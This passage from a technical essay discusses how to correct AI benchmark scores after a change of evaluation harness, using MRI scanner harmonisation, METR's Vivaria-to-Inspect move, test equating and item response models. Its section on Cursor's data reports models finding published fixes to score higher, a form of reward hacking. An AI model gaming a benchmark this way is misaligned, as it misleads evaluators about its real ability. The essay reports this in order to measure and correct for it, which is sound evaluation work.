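In the fourth row, the evaluator should fit at least a straight line and a curve. If the estimated harness effect differs noticeably between the two fits, as it did in the six-checkpoint example (6.4 points versus zero), the data don't support a correction. In the last row, the evaluator can leave a gap in the chart or re-run an old checkpoint, after which the first row applies.

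METR's time horizons fall into more than one row. Many models released since 2023 had results from both the old and new setups, so METR could compare the two trends for that period. It couldn't do this for the whole period since 2019, because it had not re-estimated any models from before 2023. It joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models, and marked the old points on the chart. The early part of that line depends on the assumption that the new setup would have given those three models similar results.

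## Re-running old checkpoints on the new harness

The most direct way to separate a harness effect from a change of model is to run anchor checkpoints on both harness versions. For anchor $j$, the difference between the two scores is

$$d_j = y_{j,\text{new}} - y_{j,\text{old}} = h + \text{noise},$$

where $h$ is the effect of the new harness. The average of $d_j$ over several anchors estimates $h$ without using release dates or assuming any trend. Brain researchers do the same with travelling participants, volunteers who have scans on one machine after another.

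### What travelling participants have shown

The Oxford-Nottingham Harmonisation resource, or ON-Harmony, is one of the most thorough collections of such scans. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 20 healthy volunteers were each scanned on six 3-tesla scanners from three manufacturers. Nine of them were also scanned five more times on one of their six scanners, for a total of 165 sessions.

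The extra scans matter because two scans of one person never match exactly, even on the same machine. This within-scanner variability is a baseline, since no correction can be expected to make scans from two machines match more closely than repeat scans from one. In ON-Harmony, nearly every group of measurements varied more between scanners than within one. For some groups, the same person's results varied as much between scanners as different people's results did on a single scanner.

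Warrington and colleagues then applied ComBat to three kinds of measurement. Variability between scanners fell towards the baseline for all three but stayed above it. The conditions were favourable to ComBat because, within each phase of the study, the same ten people visited the same six scanners, so differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between scanners.

An evaluator can get the equivalent baseline by running each anchor several times on the same harness version. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether a 3-point difference between versions is larger than the difference between two runs of the same anchor on one version.

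Agreement on who scores highest is not enough either. Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter*, scanned 116 healthy adults on a Siemens Verio and then, typically about eight weeks later, on its successor, the Skyra. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from real differences between people:

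$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scanner}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The average ICC was excellent, at 0.91 for the thickness of cortical regions and 0.98 for their volume. Yet thickness differed significantly between the scanners in 67% of regions, and volume in 91%. The middle of the frontal lobe looked thicker on the Skyra, while regions at the side and back of the brain looked thicker on the Verio. These differences nearly cancelled, so the average difference in thickness over all regions was only 0.2%. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, measured larger on the Skyra, typically by about 2%. Healthy older adults lose about 1% of its volume a year, so switching scanners could hide a year or more of real shrinkage.

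The ICC can be high even when the new harness biases scores, because it also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the new harness adds 10 points to every score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The ICC is then $625/(625 + 50 + 4) = 0.92$, even though the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

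Medawar and colleagues used two separate scanners as a stand-in for an upgrade, so they think they may have overestimated the effect of a real upgrade. Every participant was scanned on the Verio first. Nobody was scanned twice on the same machine, so the study has no within-scanner baseline of its own.

Travelling participants can also show that no correction is needed. In *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging*, some volunteers were scanned once and then, years later, scanned again on both the original scanner and a different one. The follow-up on the original scanner showed how much their brains had really changed. In diffusion scans, switching scanners hid most of the real change, and ComBat recovered it. In structural scans, the researchers found no significant scanner effect, and correcting for one anyway slightly obscured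 the real change. For the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, two ComBat variants increased the disagreement between scanners by 3 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore first use the anchors to check whether there is an effect worth removing.

When the same people have been scanned on different machines, ComBat may do as well as a correction calculated directly from those people's scans. *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization* compared the two methods on 14 people scanned on four machines. The average ICC was 0.60 in the raw data and 0.68 after either correction.

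### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Under Vivaria, METR had mostly used the Triframe and Modular scaffolds, according to a footnote in its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It now mostly uses Triframe and ReAct, which is very similar to Modular.

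To measure the effect of the move, METR compared five models on the same tasks under both systems. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes, the ratio of the new value to the old, and the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
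| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 | −0.07 |

The horizons differ by a factor of about 30, so it makes more sense to average ratios than minutes. The average change in minutes is a gain of 1.4, but only because Sonnet 4.5 gained 42 minutes, far more than GPT-4o could lose. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives a 35% drop the same weight for a weak model as for a strong one.

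The average of the five logs is −0.067, and $e^{-0.067} = 0.94$. The best single estimate is therefore that Inspect gives horizons 6% shorter than Vivaria does. The logs have a standard deviation of 0.27, so their average has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.27}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.12.$$

With only five models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, a multiplier from the $t$ distribution, which allows for small samples. The interval runs from −0.40 to 0.27 in logs, or a factor between 0.67 and 1.31.

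So the move might have cut horizons by a third, raised them by nearly a third, or done nothing. The top of the interval is almost twice the bottom, and METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. METR didn't multiply the old scores by a factor such as 0.94, which would have made the chart look more precise without good evidence that it was more accurate.

(METR published these figures before it corrected the fitting mistake in March 2026. The mistake affected the results from both systems, so the ratios should be less sensitive to it than the horizons themselves.)

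METR also compared the two systems task by task, which can reveal smaller effects. For each model, it ran a paired $t$-test, which checks whether the average difference in success rate on the same tasks is zero. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or its prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference, including Sonnet 4.5, even though its horizon grew by 34%. The two results probably differ because a strong model's horizon depends heavily on long tasks, and the suite had only 14 that take a person eight hours or more. A few extra successes on such tasks can change the horizon a lot while barely changing the average success rate.

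The systems differed little on individual tasks. Fifty-one tasks had higher success rates under Vivaria and 31 under Inspect, but only three of the differences were significant. With 170 tasks, chance alone should produce about eight.

METR also notes that all the new horizons fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but this check is too lenient to be conclusive. Those intervals are very wide (104 to 1,285 minutes for Opus 4.5), partly because they include uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to choose. As METR points out, that uncertainty is irrelevant to the comparison because both systems ran the same tasks.

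### Separating the tasks from the infrastructure

METR changed its tasks at the same time. It removed 15 of the original 170, added 73 and updated 53 others. For three models, it measured all four combinations of tasks and software, so the two changes can be separated. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
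|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Vivaria and Inspect nearly agree on the new tasks. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones, which suggests that much of the scatter in the five ratios was noise. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, lengthening o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect.

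METR concludes that most of the changes in its estimates come from new tasks and random noise, with a relatively small share from the infrastructure. The figures for o3 support this. The evidence from GPT-4o is less clear, because moving from Vivaria to Inspect on the old tasks shortened its horizon as much as switching to the new tasks on Vivaria did.

The new tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who compared only the first and final columns might have attributed the apparent acceleration to Inspect, when it came mostly from the tasks.

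### Choosing the anchors

Running the same anchor models on both versions is far more efficient than running different models on each. The logs of the five Vivaria horizons have a standard deviation of 1.28. If METR had run five models on Vivaria and five different ones from the same range on Inspect, the estimated effect would have had a standard error of 0.81 instead of 0.12. Matching the precision of the five anchors would have taken about 225 models on each system.

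Five is still a small number, though. If other models scatter as much as METR's five did, it would take 11 anchors to estimate the average factor to within about 20%, and 33 to get within 10%, which is as many models as METR had measured in total. Showing that a drop as small as 6% is real would take around 130 anchors for an 80% chance of a significant result. Medawar and colleagues similarly calculated that they needed 73 people to detect one of their smaller differences in thickness.

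Running more anchors also takes more work. METR starts six runs of each task per model, checks the results for cheating and often has to restart runs when something breaks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this typically takes at least one to two weeks per model. An evaluator with limited resources should therefore choose anchors carefully.

METR's anchors were two OpenAI models and three Anthropic models. The average factor would have been 0.74 with only the OpenAI models and 1.10 with only the Anthropic models. With so few models, that gap could be chance, but correcting one developer's models with another's anchors would be risky. None of the five came from Google, xAI or a Chinese developer.

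The checkpoints re-run as anchors should cover the range of scores that need correcting. The shortest horizon among METR's five anchors was 9.2 minutes, so they provide little information about GPT-2 or GPT-3. A checkpoint that scores close to 0% or 100% is also a poor anchor, because its score can barely move in one direction.

**Age.** Old and new models differ in more than ability. For example, older ones may not have been trained to use tools in the way a new scaffold expects, so at least one anchor should be about as old as the oldest model the evaluator wants to keep on the chart. It also helps to include an open model that the evaluator can store and reuse as an anchor for every later upgrade.

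Running an anchor model more times on each harness reduces the noise in its score difference, but each extra run helps less. Suppose a model gets the same result every time on two-thirds of 170 tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the rest, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. With one run of each task on each harness, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.1 points. With six runs, it falls to 1.3 points. After that, testing another model is usually more useful, because further repeats can't show how the upgrade affects other models.

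The evaluator should also read some of the transcripts before averaging anything. METR did this when it compared scaffolds, running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It looked for tasks on which a model did much worse in the new scaffold. Some of those failures were correct answers that had been rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Without the rescoring, part of the measured scaffold effect would have come from this scoring error. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, in case the first limit had held it back, but the horizon barely changed. Neither model's horizon differed significantly between its two scaffolds.

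### Test equating

Exam boards have long faced a similar problem. They can't reuse the same questions every year, so they need to make scores on different versions of an exam comparable, which is called test equating. One way is to have the same people take both versions, which is the same as the anchor design.

A simple method, linear equating, matches both the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. A score of $x$ on the old version becomes

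$$\hat y = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{old}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is an average and each $\sigma$ a standard deviation among the people who took both.

METR's announcement lists horizons from both the old setup and the new one for seven models. In logs, their average is 3.92 on the old setup and 3.88 on the new one, and the standard deviations are 1.47 and 1.86. The ratio of the two is 1.27, so

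$$\ln(\text{new}) = 3.88 + 1.27\,\bigl(\ln(\text{old}) - 3.92\bigr).$$

xAI's Grok 4, which was not among the seven, had a horizon of 109 minutes on the old setup. Linear equating puts it at about 129 minutes on the new one. A correction for the average alone would multiply it by 0.96 and give 105 minutes. The first figure is more plausible, because all five of the listed models with old horizons above 50 minutes rose. The average hides this because the two GPT-4 versions fell so far.

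For a single benchmark with no covariates and no shrinkage, ComBat makes essentially the same adjustment as linear equating: both match the average and spread of the two batches. With covariates, the methods differ because ComBat rescales only the part of each score that the covariates don't explain. If release date explains most of the differences between models, ComBat will leave those differences almost unchanged, even when the new test spreads strong and weak models further apart.

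Equating is the better choice when there is one benchmark and a reasonable number of anchors. ComBat can't pool information across benchmarks when there is only a single series, such as METR's time horizon. It becomes useful when there are many comparable benchmarks and few anchors, because it can combine the anchors with models that ran on only one harness version. In longitudinal ComBat, each anchor checkpoint should count as a separate subject, so that the random intercept captures everything its two runs share.

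### Models that nobody can run again

METR could no longer run some of its older models. It had still been using Vivaria when it ran two of them, GPT-4-32k and o1-preview, on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. An evaluator who knows that an upgrade is coming should also test models that are about to be withdrawn, even if only part of the new setup is ready.

For models that are no longer available, a correction from the anchors is possible but very uncertain. The interval of 0.67 to 1.31 applies to the average effect of moving to Inspect, and a single model can differ from that average. If all the scatter among the five anchors reflects real differences between models, the 95% interval for one new model is 0.41 to 2.12. On the old tasks, Grok 4's 109 minutes could then correspond to anything from 45 to 231 minutes under Inspect.

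When the tasks have changed but the harness hasn't, the tasks themselves can provide the link. Exam boards do this by including some of the same questions in both versions of an exam. Item response models, which estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, make use of those shared questions. In the simplest kind, the Rasch model, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ solves task $i$ follows

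$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - b_i,$$

where $a_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty.

Suppose an old model solved 73% of a set of tasks (log-odds 1) before its developer withdrew it. The evaluator later adds new tasks, and a current model solves 88% of the old tasks (log-odds 2) but only 50% of the new ones (log-odds 0). The new tasks are therefore 2 units harder. The old model's log-odds on them would be $1 - 2 = -1$, so it would probably have solved 27% of them. If half of the tasks in the new suite are old and half are new, the evaluator can estimate the old model's score as 50% without running it again.

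This works only if the shared tasks are equally difficult on both occasions. A task with a longer time limit or better tools is effectively a different task. For a change of harness, the model needs another term:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - b_i - c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the difficulty that harness version $k$ adds. Anchors separate $c_k$ from the models' abilities, because an anchor has the same ability on both versions.

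The choice of method therefore depends on what changed and what stayed the same:

| What changed | What the two versions share | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the tasks | Unchanged tasks, with a stored result for each | Item response model linked through the tasks |
| The harness, on one benchmark | Anchor checkpoints | Average difference, or linear equating if the spread changed too |
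| The harness, on many comparable benchmarks | A few anchor checkpoints | Longitudinal ComBat |
| The tasks and the harness | Anchor checkpoints, preferably run on all four combinations | Item response model with a harness term |

Item response models have other advantages over ComBat. They directly use pass/fail results from individual tasks, their predictions stay between 0% and 100%, and they can handle models that attempted different tasks. Their main weakness is the assumption that one number describes a model's ability. A model that is unusually good at short tasks and poor at long ones would invalidate the calculation for the withdrawn model above.

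Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted models of this kind to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Repeated runs were far from independent. In 83% of system-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, whereas a standard model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60%. An analysis that counts six runs as six independent observations will therefore understate the uncertainty, so Nguyen and Fithian added a term for the correlation between runs.

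Their results also support correcting METR's horizons on a log scale. When they put the systems' estimated abilities on METR's scale, the two sets of numbers were almost identical, so multiplying horizons by a constant factor is close to shifting every system's ability by the same amount. But they found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. GPT-4o's fall from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 lies entirely within this range, where differences in minutes mean little. It would be safer to correct abilities first and then convert them to minutes.

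The same approach can link whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses methods based on item response models to combine many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. An evaluator could enter a benchmark's two harness versions as separate benchmarks. A withdrawn model's results on unaffected benchmarks would then help place it on the scale, provided its strengths were similar across all the benchmarks.

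METR's long-run chart keeps the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and applies none of these links to them. The doubling time stays at 196 days, but those three estimates may be too high for the new scale. The equating line above would convert an old horizon of one minute to about 20 seconds, but this is a long extrapolation because the weakest of the seven models had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. An error that large is about one and a half doublings, and the chart covers roughly twelve, so the true growth rate might be about a tenth faster, which probably would not change the main conclusion.

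### Linking to longer tasks

METR soon needed still harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. From May, METR warned on its results page that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next update came on 20 November 2026, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended.

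Old anchors are of little use on very long tasks, because if a model fails all of them under both harnesses, its results can't show how the harnesses differ. Linking the two suites requires recent models that can do some of the long tasks, together with shorter tasks that both suites share. Nguyen and Fithian add that the roughly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human working time may not hold for longer tasks. If it doesn't, a line fitted to the old suite could give misleading horizons on the new one, even if the harness had no effect.

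Open-ended tasks create another difficulty when people judge the results, because the judges are part of the harness and their standards may change from year to year. In one such task, METR's researchers judged new AI evaluations that models had designed. Evaluators can guard against changing standards by storing the old answers and asking later judges to mark a sample of them again, without telling them which model wrote each answer or when.

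## When a harness change affects some models more than others

For any one benchmark, ComBat estimates a single shift for each harness version and removes it from every checkpoint's score. Averaging the differences between anchors' scores also gives a single correction for every checkpoint. Either correction can be right on average and still be badly wrong for a particular model. METR's change of software gave a hint of this, with two of the five models doing significantly better on the old system and the other three showing no clear difference.

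### Eighteen settings on two harnesses

A larger test comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) gives scores for 18 model settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software problems, under a standard harness and a stricter one. A setting is a model at one level of reasoning effort, such as "high" or "max". The standard harness let models find published fixes. Cursor was also testing its own model, Composer 2.5, although that model did badly.

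All 18 settings scored lower on the strict harness, by 0.3 to 9.1 points (mean 4.0, standard deviation 2.4). The table gives six of the settings. Its last two columns show how far a corrected standard score would be above (+) or below (−) the real strict score.

| Setting | Standard | Strict | Drop | Error after subtracting the average drop | Error after a correction that grows with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
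| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.8 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 | −2.9 | −0.7 |

Suppose an evaluator had run Opus 4.6 (max) only on the strict harness and Opus 4.8 (max) only on the standard one. The score would appear to rise from 76.06 to 91.16, or 15.1 points. Even if the evaluator knew the average drop exactly and subtracted it, the rise would be 11.1 points. The real difference between the two models on the strict harness is 6.0 points. The correction removes 4 of the 9 points it should, leaving the reported progress nearly twice the real difference.

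The strict harness also changed the order of the models, which subtracting the same number from every score can't do. Composer 2.5 fell from 9th place to last, and Opus 4.6 (max) rose from 15th to 8th.

Some of the scatter must be noise, since two runs can easily differ by a few points, and Jain gives no error bars. But I doubt that most of it is noise, because the pattern repeats. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point at both of its settings, while Opus 4.8 lost more than 8 points at its two highest. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 again lost less than a point, while Opus 4.8 (max) lost 14.1 and Composer 2.5 lost 20.7.

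The 18 settings come from only six models. Averaging within each model first gives almost the same result, a mean drop of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, but six models are a small sample for predicting the drop in a seventh. The drop also varies within a model. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at max. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt too. For example, models tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

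### A correction that grows with the score

The high scorers mostly lost more, so an obvious improvement is to let the correction depend on the score. The best-fitting line through the 18 drops is

$$\text{drop} = 4.0 + 0.43 \times (\text{standard score} - 80.3).$$

For Opus 4.8 (max), the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, close to the actual 9.1, which reduces the estimated progress over Opus 4.6 from 11.1 points to 6.5. Over all 18 settings, the typical error falls from 2.4 points to 1.5. But the line does slightly worse than the plain average for Composer 2.5, which had an ordinary score and an unusually large drop. It predicts a drop of 3.5 points, about 4 points too small.

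The line's success is also partly circular. A standard score includes whatever the model gained by finding fixes, so the models that gained most tend to have high standard scores. The drop has a correlation of 0.81 with the standard score but only 0.42 with the strict score, which is a better guide to coding ability here. A line like this would therefore be much less useful for converting strict scores into standard ones.

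Correcting in log-odds gives a worse result in this case, although log-odds earlier looked like the better scale for ComBat. The average drop is 0.26 log-odds, but Opus 4.8 (max) dropped by 0.81 and Opus 4.6 (max) by 0.015. Subtracting the average drop in log-odds would put the progress between the two models at 12.8 points.

ComBat's multiplicative term, the stretch, usually won't supply the missing slope either, because it rescales only the residual, the part of a score that the covariates and the shift don't explain.

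For example, suppose the evaluator expects Opus 4.8 (max) to score 90.2 on the standard harness, based on its release date and the average shift. Its actual score of 91.16 leaves a residual of just under 1 point. Suppose also that the stretch is 1.5, since the standard scores are about 1.5 times as spread out as the strict ones. ComBat then subtracts the shift of 4.0 and shrinks the residual by about a third, which removes another 0.3 points. The total correction is 4.3 points, but it should have been 9.1. If the score had exactly matched the expected score, the stretch would have had no effect, however high the score was.

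Without covariates, the residual is the score's full distance from the average, and the stretch behaves like a slope. In Cursor's data, matching the two harnesses' averages and spreads puts Opus 4.8 (max) at 83.4, an error of only 1.4. But this works because the same models ran on both harnesses. If newer models had run on one harness and older models on the other, matching the averages would erase real progress.

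An evaluator could extend ComBat by letting the harness change the effect of a covariate, so that the shift grows with release date or differs by developer. This needs anchors of several ages or from each developer. The extended model would still fail to capture the shift for Composer 2.5 unless the anchors included Composer or a model that responds similarly to the harness change.

### How much the pairing matters

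Cursor chose a harness change that was likely to affect models unevenly, so its results may be an unusually hard case for ComBat. Elsewhere, differences between models can be much larger than those between harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran 8 models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. It used four harnesses. Terminus-2 ran every model, and the other three were "native" harnesses, which developers make for their own models (Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude, and Gemini CLI for Gemini).

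They then fitted a mixed model, a regression in which some terms are random, as in longitudinal ComBat:

$$\text{score} = \text{baseline} + \text{model} + \text{harness} + \text{benchmark} + \text{error}.$$

The benchmark term is random and accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, model effects spanned a range of 0.451, from GPT-5 nano (lowest) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest), while harness effects spanned 0.087. Shi and colleagues conclude that harness design can affect performance but doesn't substitute for the underlying model's capability.

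This is good evidence for the average effect of each. But the ratio depends on which models are in the study, and this one included very weak ones. The three strongest models from the three developers (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) differ by only 0.106, not much more than the harnesses do.

The equation also has no term for a model suiting a particular harness, so it can't show whether such effects are small. Each model ran on two harnesses, and each native harness ran only one developer's models. The estimated advantage of Codex over Terminus-2, 0.087, is therefore how much the GPT models gained from the switch. The Claude models gained 0.042 from Claude Code and the Gemini models 0.005 from Gemini CLI. Codex may be the best harness, or GPT models may be unusually dependent on it. These runs can't distinguish the two explanations, because no Claude or Gemini model ran in Codex.

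Shi and colleagues examined this more directly in a second experiment. They selected 82 hard tasks and ran nine models once on each task in each of two harnesses. Eight of the models were not in the first experiment. Six of the nine had no native harness in the study and ran in Claude Code instead.

| Model | Native harness or Claude Code | Terminus-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% | +8.5 |
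| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7% | 15.9% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 11.0% | +2.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5% | 9.8% | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.1% | 8.5% | −2.4 |

One task is worth 1.2 points, so the small differences mean little. But GPT-5.5 gained seven tasks, while GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 gained none. The native harnesses and Claude Code had fewer timeouts than Terminus-2, which also lacks built-in tools for images and the web. Such tools help only models that can use them well.

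The largest reported swings come from SWE-bench Verified and its variants. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty submissions spanned only 8.8 points. Some of the 29.8-point range comes from changes within a scaffold rather than the choice of scaffold. Three submissions that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent from the software company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

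ComBat could correct even a 30-point change in scores if every model's score changed by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of two scaffolds on a smaller version of the benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so adding 34 points would correct both scores exactly. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the same correction would leave its score nearly 14 points too low.

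Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They had deliberately chosen models of similar ability, so this need not conflict with the Harbor result. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised one model's score by 13.0 points and the other two by 8.5 each. Subtracting the average gain of 10 points would leave an error of 3.0 points for the first model and 1.5 for the others, so this harness effect is easier to correct than Cursor's, even though Cursor's averaged only 4 points.

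(They count six reversals in the order of the models out of nine possible ones. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200, so I would put more weight on the sizes of the shifts.)

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part, and uses the two to predict results for combinations that nobody had run. If ability is the sum of these two parts, one correction per scaffold is enough. Bulut tested this by adding an interaction term for each model-scaffold pair. Among the SWE-bench Verified runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. The pair term was statistically necessary, but Bulut calls the departure from a simple sum small.

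The pair term is small compared with the differences between models, which were very large in that sample. But its standard deviation is 0.56 in log-odds, or about 14 percentage points for a model that would otherwise score 50%. The term includes unrecorded changes in scaffold versions and noise between runs, so the true interaction is probably smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the records are better, the standard deviation is 0.31, or about 8 points.

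Bulut used an additive correction to predict scores for 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for averaging the same model's other runs and ignoring the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, allowing for the scaffold reduced the error from 4.9 points to 4.1. A correction that reduces the error by less than a point, or not at all, is a weak basis for deciding which of two models with close scores is better.

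Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that "a fixed scaffold correction cannot recover a model ranking from these submissions". They compared pairs of models in pairs of scaffolds and found a significant interaction between model and scaffold in six of nine comparisons. In two of the comparisons, the scaffold that was better for one model was worse for the other. These interactions can be large. In Bulut's analysis of the same leaderboard, EPAM's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best average result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, against 38% or more in two other scaffolds.

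Teams chose their own models and scaffolds and often tuned one to fit the other, so neither analysis can show what would happen if someone paired models and scaffolds at random. I think the two analyses' findings are mostly consistent. An additive correction will usually keep GPT-4o below a far stronger model, but it can easily fail to order two models correctly when they are 5 points apart.

### Prompts and scoring code

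Like scaffolds, changes to the wording of questions in a new harness version can cause these interactions. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and used language models to reword each problem about 20 times without changing the answer. Eight fairly small open models then answered every version.

Rewording the problems turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school mathematics problems. It got 38.2% of them right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, solved 9.0% of a harder set as originally worded, and it solved another 37.6% at least once when they were reworded. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the balance shifted from gains toward losses as the original score rose, with a correlation of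 0.98.

Some of that correlation is arithmetic. A model that starts at 9% can't lose more than 9 points, and one at 93% can't gain more than 7. The measure also counts a problem as lost if any one of about 20 rewordings breaks it, so a single new prompt would have a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still, the direction matters for ComBat. If a new wording tends to hurt strong models and help weak ones, the average shift could be near zero while the gap between the models changes. (There is some common ground, since the models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording did the most damage.)

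A fixed harness can also distort comparisons when the models change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models wrote code to solve 50 programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that the model was getting worse.

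A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the June version had started adding text around its code, including marks that display it neatly on a web page. The scorer submitted everything to the test system, and the marks made valid code fail. A revised version of the study also reports the results after removing the extra text:

| Model | March, original scorer | June, original scorer | March, text removed | June, text removed |
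|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

Removing the extra text added nothing to the March version of GPT-4's score but 60 points to the June version's, which turned a fall of 42 points into a rise of 18. The average gain across the four model versions was 32.5 points. If an evaluator had added that average to every score, GPT-4 would still have appeared to lose 42 points, so the evaluator had to fix the scorer and mark the stored answers again.

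The original result still meant something, because the prompt had asked for code only and the June version didn't follow that instruction. Software that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program would have stopped working. The reply describes this as a change in behaviour rather than in capability.

The study's other famous result, on identifying prime numbers, is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues first tested the models only on primes. According to the reply, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the March version scored higher because of its usual guess. The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The reply had found all the models about equally bad, but its composite numbers had no factors below 30, which ruled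 out easy cases such as even numbers.

The prompt explains much of the fall in GPT-4's accuracy between March and June. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a decline of about 9 points. Adding that one sentence to the harness raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but only 0.1 in June, because the June version answered without showing any reasoning. The apparent decline therefore grew to 33 points.

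### Is there a harness-free ability to recover?

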